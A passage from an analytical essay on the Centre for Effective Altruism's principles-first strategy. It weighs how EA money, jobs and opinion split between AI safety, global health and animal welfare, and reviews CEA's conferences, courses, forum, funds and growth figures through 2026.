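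McCurdy replied to Besceli in June 2026 that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone", so CEA needed some way to measure whether people act, even if every metric has flaws. The philosopher Richard Chappell added that if EA is working well, failing to grow would be a serious loss. McCurdy also asked for evidence of where CEA was harming the community's health. CEA is in a better position than its critics to collect such evidence. For example, it could ask students which cause they favour before and after an introductory course, and whether they felt free to disagree with the organiser.

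CEA plans to grow much faster from 2027. To give staff time to prepare, Robinson and Howie set a growth target of 10–15% for 2026, below what CEA had achieved in 2025. In *Growing requires growth* (2026), which McCurdy published when she decided to leave CEA, she recalled using much of the groups team's time for the growth work, and wrote that "the Groups team suffered". She stood by the decision, because CEA would otherwise have had no way to set and track its growth targets. Her account is clearer evidence that pursuing growth harmed CEA's other work than anything in Besceli's essay. It doesn't show that organisers pushed anyone towards AI, but many people first compare causes in a local group, and organisers who get less support will find it harder to run those discussions well.

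## How much of effective altruism's money and work goes to AI

AI probably does not receive most of EA's money, although much of the argument about CEA assumes that it already takes most of EA's resources. In 2025 the largest EA-aligned funder spent about 16% of its giving on technical AI safety. Its other work on AI adds to that, but it has since promised billions of dollars to malaria and other global health programs. The assumption is closer to the truth for the much smaller sums spent on building the EA community, and perhaps for the careers of the people in it.

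### Coefficient Giving and GiveWell in 2025

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year and over 50% more than in 2024. Of this, $157 million went to technical AI safety research, up from $46 million in 2024. If the 2024 total was about $670 million, funding for technical safety rose from about 7% to about 16% of the total and accounted for roughly a third of the growth in giving.

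Most of the other large sums go through GiveWell, which raised $616 million in the twelve months to January 2026 and directed $427 million to programs in 32 countries. It estimated that these programs would save 86,000 lives (GiveWell, 2026).

The two totals overlap because Coefficient Giving pays for some of the grants that GiveWell recommends. If it paid for all $427 million of those grants, the combined total was $1 billion, and technical AI safety got $157 million of that, or 15.7%. If it paid for none, the combined total was $1.427 billion and the share was 11%. The true share is probably nearer 11%, since donors put $479 million into GiveWell's own three funds that year.

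This is a minimum for AI as a whole because it leaves out work on AI policy, training for people who want to enter the field, and grants from smaller funders such as Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving published no total for all its AI work. For AI to have received half of its 2025 giving, AI work other than technical research would have had to cost more than $343 million, over twice the technical budget. For AI to have received half of the $1.427 billion, that other work would have had to cost about $557 million. The first is conceivable, but the second is hard to believe because the same billion dollars also funded work on pandemics, farm animals, housing and global health.

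Animal welfare's share is even harder to estimate. Coefficient Giving said that its work so far had improved the lives of over 3 billion animals, but gave no yearly spending figure. AI may well get several times as much money as animal welfare, but showing this would require the grants database.

### Malaria in 2026

Coefficient Giving first set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. In July it raised this to $1 billion, which *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) described as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". But on 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. With the 2026 money, this comes to $4.5 billion over three years.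 The yearly average of $1.5 billion is more than the 2025 letter reported for all causes combined.

Grants have lagged behind these commitments. By the end of November 2026, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations that year, worth about $373 million, which left more than $600 million of the 2026 commitment still to be granted. The $373 million is still more than twice what technical AI safety got in 2025.

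Coefficient Giving is also expanding its AI work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers were short of time and some would spend it starting organisations that could use more money later. By autumn, Coefficient Giving said it was "urgently scaling" its work on AI and biosecurity. Outsiders cannot tell whether AI's share rose or fell in 2026 until it publishes totals for the year.

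The funder's leaders have been paying more attention to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon, so the malaria money is not a sign that the funder has become less worried about AI. Berger spent most of his time there on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, but he now treats continued fast progress in AI as the default.

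This is partly because of how the funder divides its money. It has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns, meaning that the last dollar in each fund should do about as much good as the last in any other. Suppose that the best AI projects do ten times as much good per dollar as bed nets, but that there are only enough good researchers to use $200 million. A funder following this rule would stop there and put the next billion into nets. The split of its budget would then reflect how much money each field can use well, and would be weak evidence of which problem it considers most important.

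The AI boom is also one reason for the malaria funding. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, provides most of Coefficient Giving's funds and has long wanted to spend faster. Reid explained that both organisations expect many more donors to support global health in the next few years. By then the cheapest ways to save lives will already be funded, so a dollar does more good now. Much of the expected new money would come from people who own shares in AI companies.

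Money from AI can therefore fund other causes. For example, Coefficient Giving has promised a bed-net charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

### Movement-building money

The claim that AI dominates is more accurate for movement-building, which covers conferences, student groups, careers advice and training. CEA, for instance, got most of its funding in 2024 from the team that works on catastrophic risks.

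Coefficient Giving's movement-building money comes mainly from its catastrophic-risk team and its Effective Giving & Careers fund, whose grantees include the careers adviser Probably Good. It has not published a yearly figure for the team's movement-building spending, so the team's share depends on a guess. The team supplied 90% of the two combined in 2025 if it spent nine dollars for every dollar from the fund, and 75% if it spent three. Coefficient Giving gave the fund nearly three times as much to spend in 2026 as in 2025. If the team's spending stayed the same, its share would fall from 90% to about 75%, or from 75% to about 50%.

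So the catastrophic-risk team may now dominate less than it did when Robinson wrote his post. Some of its money also goes to work on pandemics and to general EA groups whose members may choose any cause. The evidence therefore does not show that most movement-building money goes to AI projects.

These sums are much smaller than the grants for global health. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave the charity Malaria Consortium $62.6 million to hand out bed nets in three Nigerian states and the capital territory. That one grant is larger than the total of about $49 million that CEA had received from Open Philanthropy and FTX's Future Fund by August 2022. Someone who knows EA through its conferences and someone who knows it through its grants could reasonably disagree about its main cause.

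### Jobs

Spending is also a poor guide to what people in EA do for a living, since a movement could easily give most of its money to malaria programs while most of its graduates work on AI. The Nigerian grant will deliver more than 16 million nets, and many of the people who hand them out have probably never heard of EA. AI safety grants pay for researchers, many of whom came through the community. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $157 million would pay for about 630 of them for a year.

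Many people work on AI safety in jobs that no donor pays for, so charitable budgets do not include them. Berger wrote that some people Coefficient Giving tries to hire think safety work at a large AI company would be about as useful, and that they could earn millions of dollars a year there.

MATS, a mentoring program for new AI safety researchers, began with five fellows and now runs several groups a year of around 100 people each. It reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. At that rate, even two groups a year would add about 160 people a year to the field.

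Abi Olvera went to an EA conference in 2017 while on a diplomatic posting in West Africa. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Olvera argues that AI safety is turning into a separate movement from EA, because the field has its own ways of recruiting people and many join because they care about AI and not because of EA. Olvera also knows people working on computer chips or cybersecurity who would rather not be labelled "AI safety", let alone EA.

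The share of EA jobs in AI therefore depends heavily on who counts as an EA worker. AI might well have the most jobs of any cause if every AI safety researcher counts, but nobody knows how much smaller the number would be if only those who consider themselves part of EA did. Counting job advertisements would not settle this, because the best-known job board belongs to 80,000 Hours, which decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI, and its listings partly reflect that choice. It would be better to ask staff at organisations in each cause whether EA influenced their decision to work there.

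### What people in EA say they prioritise

The most recent figures on opinion come from the 2024 EA Survey, reported in Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* About 1,850 people rated how much of EA's resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none to "top priority".

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
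| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

On average, AI and global health were tied. The percentages in the first column add up to more than 100, so some people must have called more than one cause a top priority. The share who put only AI at the top is therefore at most 35%, and probably lower.

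In the first survey, in 2015, global health and poverty was clearly ahead of every other cause. AI has risen steadily since then, and between 2022 and 2024 only AI and animal welfare gained support.

The survey also asked respondents to divide EA's resources by percentage. On average they gave about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to long-term causes including global catastrophic risks, and 24% to helping animals in the near term. AI would get only part of the 35%, because that category also covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

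One reader wondered whether the question undercounted support for AI, since someone who expects AGI within ten years might regard AI as a near-term problem. This probably made little difference, because people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the long-term category and less to the near-term ones.

The gap between more and less engaged members is larger. Those who described themselves as highly engaged would give 38.9% to long-term causes and 29.6% to near-term help for people, while less engaged members would give 29.7% and 45.8%. A newcomer who mostly meets organisers and conference regulars will therefore hear more about AI than she would from average members.

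The people who run EA organisations probably lean further in the same direction. CEA's staff favoured existential risk in 2023, but they each named several priorities instead of dividing up a budget, so their answers can't be compared with the 38.9%.

The EA Survey's figures also have limitations, because people chose whether to take part and their answers are now two years old. AI systems have improved greatly since 2024, and some members who doubted the case for AI safety then may have changed their minds, as Berger did. But about two-thirds of respondents in 2024 did not rate AI as a top priority, which rules out one popular version of the claim, that nearly everyone in EA thought AI mattered most.

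Members' wishes and the known spending differ most clearly on animals. A quarter of the $1.427 billion that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell may have moved in 2025 is about $350 million. Since GiveWell's money goes to people, Coefficient Giving would have had to spend over a third of its budget on animals to reach that amount.

### The money expected from Anthropic

All these proportions could change when Anthropic's founders and staff start giving away their stock. The AI company first sold stock to the public in November 2026, at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates three sources of charitable money: a fund that the company owns, staff pledges and the company's match, and the founders' pledges. The table uses the closing price on 23 November, $87.64 a share, to value all three.

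| Source | Approximate value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company has contributed the shares, but has set no timetable for spending |
| Staff pledges | $21 billion | An outside estimate, from the news site TechCrunch |
| Company match for staff pledges | $49 billion | The match is in the plan documents; the amount is TechCrunch's estimate |
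| Seven founders' pledges | $118 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders can withdraw them |

Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their stake. The share filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The pledges stayed the same as their value rose from about $38 billion in March, at the company's private valuation, to $79 billion by late October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the offering price.

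The offering gives these shares a public price and will eventually let their holders sell them. Most staff have to wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to a year. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor sets money aside for charity and chooses the recipients later. These funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year, so the money could stay in them for years. Very little of the money from these shares can have affected how much EA spent on AI in 2026.

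Keeping control of the company is a common reason for founders to delay giving, but it may matter less at Anthropic. According to Sataua, an Anthropic founder could give away 98% of his shares and still help decide how the founders vote their controlling share.

#### Where the donors say it will go

The causes that Anthropic and its founders have named so far are not typical of EA. The company has promised $200 million for research on how AI affects jobs and how to deal with those effects, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first recipients of the Bay Area money included a food bank and a winter shelter. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This contribution is political spending rather than charity, but it is the closest of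 the four to AI safety. It makes up about 9% of the $440 million total.

The Public Benefit Fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the founders' pledge as a response to the danger that wealth will become too concentrated. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children (AsiaOne, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

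Predictions that Anthropic employees' donations will go to EA causes rest mostly on personal connections to EA. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* pointed out that Amodei and another founder, Jack Clark, have publicly pledged to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, over twice as many as from four rival AI companies combined. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which hopes to advise such donors.

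The connections are real but easy to exaggerate. Thirty people are under 1% of Anthropic's staff, which had reached about 5,300 by November. Amodei and his sister and co-founder, Daniela, have distanced themselves from EA. Some AI safety groups would also refuse the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives because it has to judge their products impartially.

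Critics on the EA Forum also worry that AI company staff will fund safety groups that suit their employer and avoid those campaigning to pause AI. Nobody can test this until the donations begin. Charities for many causes are hoping for a share. The philosopher Peter Singer sees a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty, and Woo wrote in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that groups that help wild animals could also benefit. These hopes come from people who want to receive or direct the money, and they don't show what the donors have decided.

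Even 2% of the founders' $112 billion pledge would be $2.2 billion, more than Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together moved in 2025. If the founders had given that much to technical AI safety that year, the field's share of the combined total would have been about 65% instead of 11%. If they had given it all to global health, AI safety's share would have been about 4%. Either result would describe effective altruism only if the founders' money counts as EA money, and the Amodeis might well say that it doesn't.

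## What CEA's programs did under the strategy

CEA's running costs were $21.8 million in 2025, about 2% of what Coefficient Giving gave away that year. CEA affects people's choice of cause mainly by deciding whom to admit to conferences, what newcomers should read and which forum posts to promote. Since Robinson announced the principles-first policy in August 2024, CEA has dropped the catastrophic-risk theme from one conference and opened a fund for AI, while most of its other programs have stayed open to every cause. It has published detailed figures on participation, but very few on which causes participants heard about or chose.

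### Conferences

Robinson's breakdown of EA Global's main-stage content covers only 2023, the year before he joined CEA. Existential risk made up about 43% of that content, global health and development about 14%, and animal welfare about 10%. The remaining third wasn't about any one cause. AI's share was probably lower than 43%, because existential risk also includes engineered pandemics.

These figures leave out meetups, workshops and speed meetings. Robinson pointed out that counting them would raise the cross-cause share, because CEA organises many of these sessions around a skill or a career stage.

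Even so, existential risk made up 64% of the main-stage content on particular causes, while community members would give only about 35% of EA's resources to long-term causes. CEA broke no promise, since Robinson had argued against copying the survey. But a newcomer who judged the community's priorities from the main stages would have overestimated its focus on existential risk.

CEA does not appear to have published the same breakdown for 2024, 2025 or 2026. This is the most serious gap in the evidence on its conferences, because the 2023 breakdown predates the strategy and can't show what the strategy changed.

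Applicants to EA Global usually have to make the same kind of case for admission, whether they campaign for farmed fish or research AI. Robinson named one notable exception to CEA's practice of accepting people from a range of causes, the 2024 Bay Area conference on global catastrophic risks. Admission to that event depended on an applicant's subject as well as their reasoning.

The 2025 Bay Area conference, which had no theme, was the biggest EA Global in the United States since 2022, according to Robinson and Howie. The general format evidently did not keep people away, even in the region where most of the leading AI companies are based. CEA was also trying harder to attract people by then, so it is hard to say how much the format mattered. A conference without a theme can also still consist largely of talks on AI.

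Robert Harling, announcing the dates of the 2026 event for CEA, wrote that EA Global London, held in summer 2025, had been the largest and highest-rated so far. CEA counted 2,943 people at EA Global in 2025, up from 2,294 in 2024, and Robinson and Howie (2026) said CEA had not lowered the bar for admission. The ratings are weak evidence about whether the events struck a good balance between AI and other causes, because people who disliked the amount of AI content may have stopped applying and so would not have filled in the feedback form.

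Conferences also bring in donors. At events in 2025, 151 people pledged to give 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, and another 205 took a trial pledge. Counting each trial pledge as a tenth of a full one gives a total of 171.5, up 76% from 2024. In New York, 8% of attendees took a full or trial pledge. This work fits a principles-first strategy well because people can commit to giving effectively before they choose a cause.

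Estimates of the pledges' value have fallen a great deal. In March 2025, Robinson and Howie reported that 203 pledges from the last nine months of 2024 would lead to $9.8 million in lifetime donations, or about $48,000 each. A year later they valued each full pledge at $15,000, for a 2025 total of $2.6 million. The lower figure counts only donations that people would not otherwise have made, so it better measures what the events achieved.

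A cause with little time on the main stage can still benefit from EA Global. *10 years of EA Global* describes how researchers inspired by EA were among the first to take the welfare of farmed shrimp seriously. Others then funded the cause, talked about it and worked on it, and the Shrimp Welfare Project has since improved conditions on farms around the world. EA Global helped by giving the subject a platform. This is one success, chosen by someone who had a small part in it, but a conference on AI alone would have been unlikely to produce a result like it.

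### The introductory course and the bootcamp

CEA's introductory course probably had more influence than EA Global on what newcomers think EA is. In the first three weeks of the 2024 syllabus, as Robinson described it, the course taught that some ways of helping do far more good than others, with examples from global health, and asked students to extend their empathy to animals. The next three weeks covered longtermism, the risks of AI, and the "most important century" thesis (that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history). In the last weeks, the course encouraged students to think for themselves, introduced less common causes and turned to putting the ideas into practice.

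The mix is fair by time alone, but global health and animal welfare appeared mainly as illustrations of general ideas, whereas the course used its three middle weeks to argue for a particular view of the world in which AI matters enormously. A student could therefore learn the method through examples like malaria and still take AI to be the conclusion. There is a decent reason for the difference, since few people need persuading that a child's death from malaria is bad, while the case for worrying about AI takes a while to explain. It would still be better to ask students to think for themselves before those weeks than after them.

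Robinson and Howie wrote in March 2025 that the online courses were still far from realising their potential, and planned to expand and rename them. The number of people who finished a course rose from 561 in 2024 to 769 in 2025. These totals don't show whether graduates changed their minds about any cause.

In 2025 CEA also launched a four-day online bootcamp for people who want to move into a high-impact career. It had considered building on its usual eight-week format but chose a short, intensive one. Because the bootcamp is built around changing careers, it probably leaves less room than the eight-week course for doubts about which problem to work on. The most useful thing to know about the bootcamp would be which causes its participants moved into, but Robinson and Howie did not report this.

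### Groups at pilot universities

CEA works especially closely with the groups at a few pilot universities. Robinson and Howie described this program as a way to reach very talented students, and CEA gave it priority even though it added few people to the headline totals. Staff helped revive several groups, including Stanford's.

Attendance at the pilot groups' introductory events tripled, from 205 people in 2024 to 638 in 2025. The number of people who finished an introductory course rose from 113 to 235, and the number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84. Part of this growth came from groups that had been weak or inactive in 2024.

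The same figures provide some evidence on whether a group can teach many students as carefully as a few. The number of course graduates for every 100 people at introductory events fell from 55 in 2024 to 37 in 2025. But the number of highly engaged members for every 100 graduates rose slightly, from 32 to 36, which suggests that the teaching had not got worse for those who stayed. The numbers are small, and some students may have joined a course without going to an introductory event.

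None of this shows what the students decided to work on. Robinson said only that CEA supports groups whose members favour a variety of causes. A group could meet that standard with two members interested in animal welfare and 40 in AI, or the reverse.

### The EA Forum

A principles-first policy should be easiest to carry out on the EA Forum, where anyone can argue for any cause and others can answer, but the forum was also the program that CEA cut back. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng (2026) estimated that its staff fell from the equivalent of about five full-time employees to about two during 2025, and then to a little over one and a half in 2026. Cheng had led the team for about two years before leaving CEA for 80,000 Hours.

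Cheng had wanted to focus on getting better writing from a small group of strong contributors. This didn't fit CEA's goals at the time, so her team worked mostly on growth. She was proud that the team hit every target, but she had mixed feelings about the choice. She thought it made sense to focus on putting effective altruism into practice if the other half of the project, working out how to do the most good, was healthy, but she was not convinced that it was.

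Cheng's account carries some weight because she ran the program and had no obvious reason to make it look worse. She also saw that engagement, the measure CEA was using, could mislead. Community disputes produced the most activity on the forum and the worst comment sections, so a team that only wanted more engagement would have had reason to welcome them. Cheng would have preferred a smaller, healthier forum to a larger one more like the rest of the internet.

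The cuts had little visible effect on participation. About 11,400 people logged in during 2025, 1% more than in 2024, and the number who read at least 20 posts and wrote something stayed at about 1,800. Nobody seems to have measured whether the arguments got better or worse.

In 2026 the forum team stopped pursuing growth, except in its work on a listing of jobs and other opportunities. Toby Tremlett, who took over from Cheng, began with a new homepage. In *The Featured Page*, Tremlett (2026) explained that the homepage would highlight posts that could change how an impartial person uses her money or career. A post has to be engaging, clear and honest, and take seriously the idea of helping others impartially and on the largest possible scale. An essay arguing that EA should spend more or less on AI could qualify.

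These rules don't favour AI, but they leave a lot to the editor's judgment. Tremlett expected moderators to choose about six posts a week and readers' votes to add about two. During the trial period, he was the only moderator choosing posts. The voting rule was partly meant to catch good posts that moderators had missed or disliked. Posts about the community don't qualify automatically, however many votes they get. Tremlett guessed that many criticisms of CEA would stay off the page for this reason, though one that might lead people to fund or start an alternative could be included. He invited readers to tell him if he was getting this wrong.

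Some readers disliked the layout, and one thought the criteria would exclude posts that inspire people without changing their priorities. The old front page remained available. Tremlett planned to look at a few weeks of data before deciding whether to keep the new one.

### What the forum chose to debate

CEA has more influence over the forum's themed events, since its staff decide which ones to run. The EA Forum's list of events includes seven debates, four of which have AI or AGI in the title. Those four include a 2023 series on pausing AI, a 2024 week on AI welfare, and a 2026 week on EA and AI. Of the other three, one was a comparison of two ways of improving the long-term future, and another was about whether an extra $100 million would do more good for animals or for global health.

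That last debate, in October 2024, involved neither AI nor existential risk. Its discussion thread drew 380 comments, compared with 24 for the AI welfare week and 85 for a March 2026 debate on AGI and animals. Comment counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that forum users had plenty to say about other causes when CEA gave them the opportunity.

Most of the debates about AI also involved comparing priorities. Tremlett's *Propose a debate topic* recalled that the 2024 debate week was about whether AI welfare should be an EA priority. *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* asked whether AGI that goes well for people would probably go well for animals too. The answer affects whether an animal advocate should keep working on today's farms or turn to how AI systems will treat animals. Such debates are close to what MacAskill asked of the forum, and are what a principles-first organisation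 might hold if it took AI seriously.

Forum users helped choose the March 2026 debate topic. They had earned the right to propose and vote on topics by raising $15,000 for the Donation Election, an annual event in which users vote on which charities should share a fund. Tremlett then told them that the most popular proposal touched on the forum's policy on politics, and CEA ran the third-placed entry instead. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) referred voters to an earlier warning about legal and practical constraints. Users could therefore choose a topic only within CEA's limits, which in this case concerned politics rather than any particular cause.

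The forum held a Donation Election each year from 2023 to 2025. The events listed for the 2026 giving season include a week on funding strategy, a week for charities to explain how they would use extra money, and a celebration of donations, but no election. Without an election, CEA would lose a rare chance to see which charities its most active readers favour when dividing real money, even if the amount, $15,000, is small.

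The forum also held a week in August 2026 on "cluelessness", the worry that nobody can foresee enough of an action's effects to know whether it does more good than harm. This worry challenges expected-value reasoning itself, so it applies to bed nets as well as AI. An organisation interested only in filling AI jobs would have had little reason to hold the week.

### The newsletter

Tremlett writes the EA Newsletter and chooses the posts for the forum's regular digests. The newsletter passed 60,000 subscribers in mid-2025, which makes it one of CEA's channels with the widest reach. Only 14,535 people clicked on any of its links that year, though that was up from 12,354 in 2024.

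In 2024 Robinson said the newsletter was meant to be relevant to a variety of causes. He roughly agreed with most of CEA's older guidance on choosing content and dividing introductory material between causes, but he had not written it and expected to depart from it in places. Counting the newsletter's links by cause would show how far it meets its aim. It would also help Robinson notice his own habits, which matter because he edits so much of what people in EA read.

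### Animal welfare and AI at EA Funds

The Animal Welfare Fund was at first the most active of the four funds that CEA gained in its July 2025 merger with EA Funds. It raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Under its full-time chair, Karolina Sarek, it published a three-year strategy and started looking for promising grants instead of waiting for applications. The other three funds did little beyond routine work while CEA looked for people to lead them.

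In its first months as a home for cause-specific funds, CEA made the most progress on animal welfare, which doesn't fit the view that it is an AI organisation despite its general name. But CEA inherited the Animal Welfare Fund, and the fund's donors chose the cause themselves, so the fund's success is better evidence that CEA allowed work on animal welfare than that CEA favoured the cause.

Robinson and Howie planned to relaunch the Long-Term Future Fund with an updated scope and name. In August 2026 its managers closed it, and EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund with new full-time staff. Since 2017, the old fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. The Animal Welfare Fund raised more than a quarter of that amount in 2025, and EA Funds said it hoped the AI fund would follow a similar path.

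The new fund will mostly support technical AI safety and AI governance, along with training and forecasting that help those fields. It may also fund work on digital minds or on making the future go especially well, but it expects these to be a small minority of its grants. It named MacAskill's essay on the age of AGI as one source of ideas for such work. It will support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. Most grants will be below $150,000, because the fund wants to help people start new projects. EA Funds expects large sums from the AI industry to reach philanthropy soon and thinks too few organisations are ready to use them, so a first grant of $25,000 could matter a lot.

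#### Why the old fund closed

Caleb Parikh, who had led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026) that the fund was closing partly because many other funders now support AI safety and its managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them. He also doubted that full-time grantmakers develop the deepest understanding of a field, since they spend so little time building organisations or doing research. The old fund had relied on people who did that work and made grants on the side, while the new fund is betting on full-time grantmakers.

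According to Parikh, some of the grants he was keenest on while working inside CEA went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to policy. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risk for CEA. Over time, he found himself adjusting what he was willing to consider to suit CEA. He thought this was a reasonable trade for CEA to make, but not one he wanted to make himself. The new fund can still make such grants, and EA Funds is trying to make the process easier.

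Robinson had worried that a scandal in AI safety could hurt animal advocates. Parikh's experience shows that the same concern can also limit AI safety work, because an AI grantmaker inside a general EA organisation may turn down an unusual project that could hurt people working on other causes.

The old fund had about $3.7 million left. Parikh and his colleagues gave roughly $0.9 million of it to the new fund and kept control of the other $2.8 million, most of which they planned to distribute through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform from Oliver Habryka, a critic of CEA who was one of the old fund's managers. On the platform, evaluators rank projects and each funder decides whose rankings to follow. Lightcone waived its fees on the money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader approved of the plan but said fees were a minor issue compared with the many grants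 that, in such a small field, will go to the evaluators' friends and former colleagues.

#### What donors can now tell from the name

The change of name from the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund makes CEA's work easier to understand. Parikh acknowledged that the old fund had a broadly longtermist remit but had in practice become mostly about AI. Someone who gave to it to prevent pandemics could have been surprised by where her money went, and the new name makes that mistake unlikely. Savoie had asked EA organisations for roughly this kind of openness about their scope.

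The loss affects longtermist projects unrelated to AI. Since 2023, Giving What We Can had supported work on catastrophic risks through two organisations' funds, one of which belongs to Longview Philanthropy. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that both are closing. Giving What We Can lists the new AI fund among the programs its donors can support but doesn't recommend it yet, because it hasn't evaluated the new team or the fund's narrower remit.

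CEA now runs one fund each for AI, animals, global health and EA's infrastructure, but the amounts behind them may differ enormously. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the AI fund with a breakdown by cause area, and the first is due before the end of 2026. Publishing the same breakdown for all four funds would provide the clearest evidence so far of how CEA divides resources between causes.

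### Growth, staff and spending

CEA aimed to increase participation at each level of its engagement funnel by 7.5–10% in 2025, and it reported growth of 20–25%. The table shows its counts for some of the programs and the changes calculated from them.

| People who took part | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read three or more pages of CEA's introductory website | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
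| Clicked a link in the newsletter | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Attended EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Attended a regional EAGx conference | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
| Attended an EA Summit, a smaller introductory event | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
| Finished an online course | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| Finished a course at a pilot university | 113 | 235 | +108% |

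CEA gave higher figures for two of these changes, 20% for the EAGx conferences and 209% for the pilot university courses, but its own counts don't support them. The second error seems to come from reading "about twice as many" as growth of 200%. Neither error makes much difference to the overall result, which beat the target comfortably.

Some of this growth was easier to achieve than the rest. The number of people at the lowest level of the funnel rose from about 47,000 to 58,000, probably mostly because 9,200 more people read a few pages of a website. The summits grew because CEA ran nine of them, up from three. The top level, which counts people in high-impact jobs, grew from about 2,250 to 2,700, but CEA lost access to the employment data in November and estimated the rest of the year. CEA had also put no resources into raising that number directly, so the increase may be due more to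 earlier years than to the new strategy.

The results also followed two years of decline, which Robinson and Howie described as moderate. If a program had lost 10% of its participants in 2023 and another 10% in 2024, growth of 25% would only have brought it back to about where it started.

CEA's spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023. CEA cut it by about a quarter in 2024, mostly by running cheaper events. In 2025 it spent $21.8 million, 7% more than in 2024, but that included EA Funds' running costs and an Oxford office that CEA had taken over during the year. Without them, spending rose by only 0.4%, while CEA reached many more people.

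Over the same year, CEA's staff grew from 42 to 66. Thirteen of the 38 people who joined transferred from EA Funds or from the operations team at Effective Ventures. CEA's own operations team grew from five people to 16, which accounts for almost half of the net increase. That growth was largely preparation for running CEA as an independent charity, so the number of people running conferences or courses did not increase as much as the total headcount.

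Robinson and Howie's best guess was that CEA had become substantially more cost-effective. That is reasonable if a typical participant in 2025 went on to do about as much good as one in 2024, but CEA doesn't know whether they did. Robinson and Howie acknowledged they needed better evaluation, and in January 2026 they brought in Rory Fenton to lead both that work and strategy.

These figures don't show the balance between causes. A former student adds one to the top level of the funnel whether they join an AI safety team or a malaria charity. CEA could have doubled or halved its work on AI and reported the same growth. It already looks up where people work to count them, so sorting those 2,700 jobs by cause should take little extra effort. Critics would learn more about CEA's influence from that breakdown than from any conference agenda.

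CEA has not yet reported whether it is meeting its growth target of 10–15% for 2026.

### Leaving Effective Ventures and planning for 2027

CEA announced its plan to leave Effective Ventures shortly before Robinson became chief executive. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism Spinout Costs* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 towards the British costs of becoming legally independent, alongside another for the American costs. Open Philanthropy, CEA's main funder for work on global catastrophic risks, made the British grant from its budget for those risks.

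The separation took longer than CEA had planned. In early 2026 CEA was the last project left inside Effective Ventures, and a forum user asked why it still needed to leave. CEA answered that it wanted a structure designed for one organisation. For example, Effective Ventures needs a chief executive in each country, but the new CEA would need only one. CEA aimed to finish by the middle of 2026. It now has its own legal entities but does not appear to have announced that the move is complete.

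CEA does not seem to have published a strategy for 2027, although the current one expires at the end of December. Robinson and Howie plan faster growth from 2027 and want it to come mainly at the later stages of the funnel. Based on recent conversations at CEA, Cheng expects the next strategy to start covering the half of effective altruism that she thought CEA had neglected. It would do so by making sure that people keep working out how to do the most good, and perhaps get better at it. She added that she did not mean CEA should do the research itself.

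## How politicians, the press and the public see the link to AI

CEA can decide what is presented at its own events, but it has much less influence over what outsiders think effective altruism is. In early 2025, hardly any Americans could have explained the term. By the autumn of 2026, Trump administration officials were using it as a label for an enemy, nearly all of them when talking about AI.

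### CEA's plan for the brand

Improving EA's brand was one of the main aims of CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026. Robinson and Howie thought more people would join if they knew what EA was. They also thought a steadier reputation would help EA reach donors, make it easier for members to work outside EA organisations, and raise morale. They wanted outsiders to like and understand EA better, and planned a network of spokespeople. They did not mention AI in any of the goals they listed for 2025.

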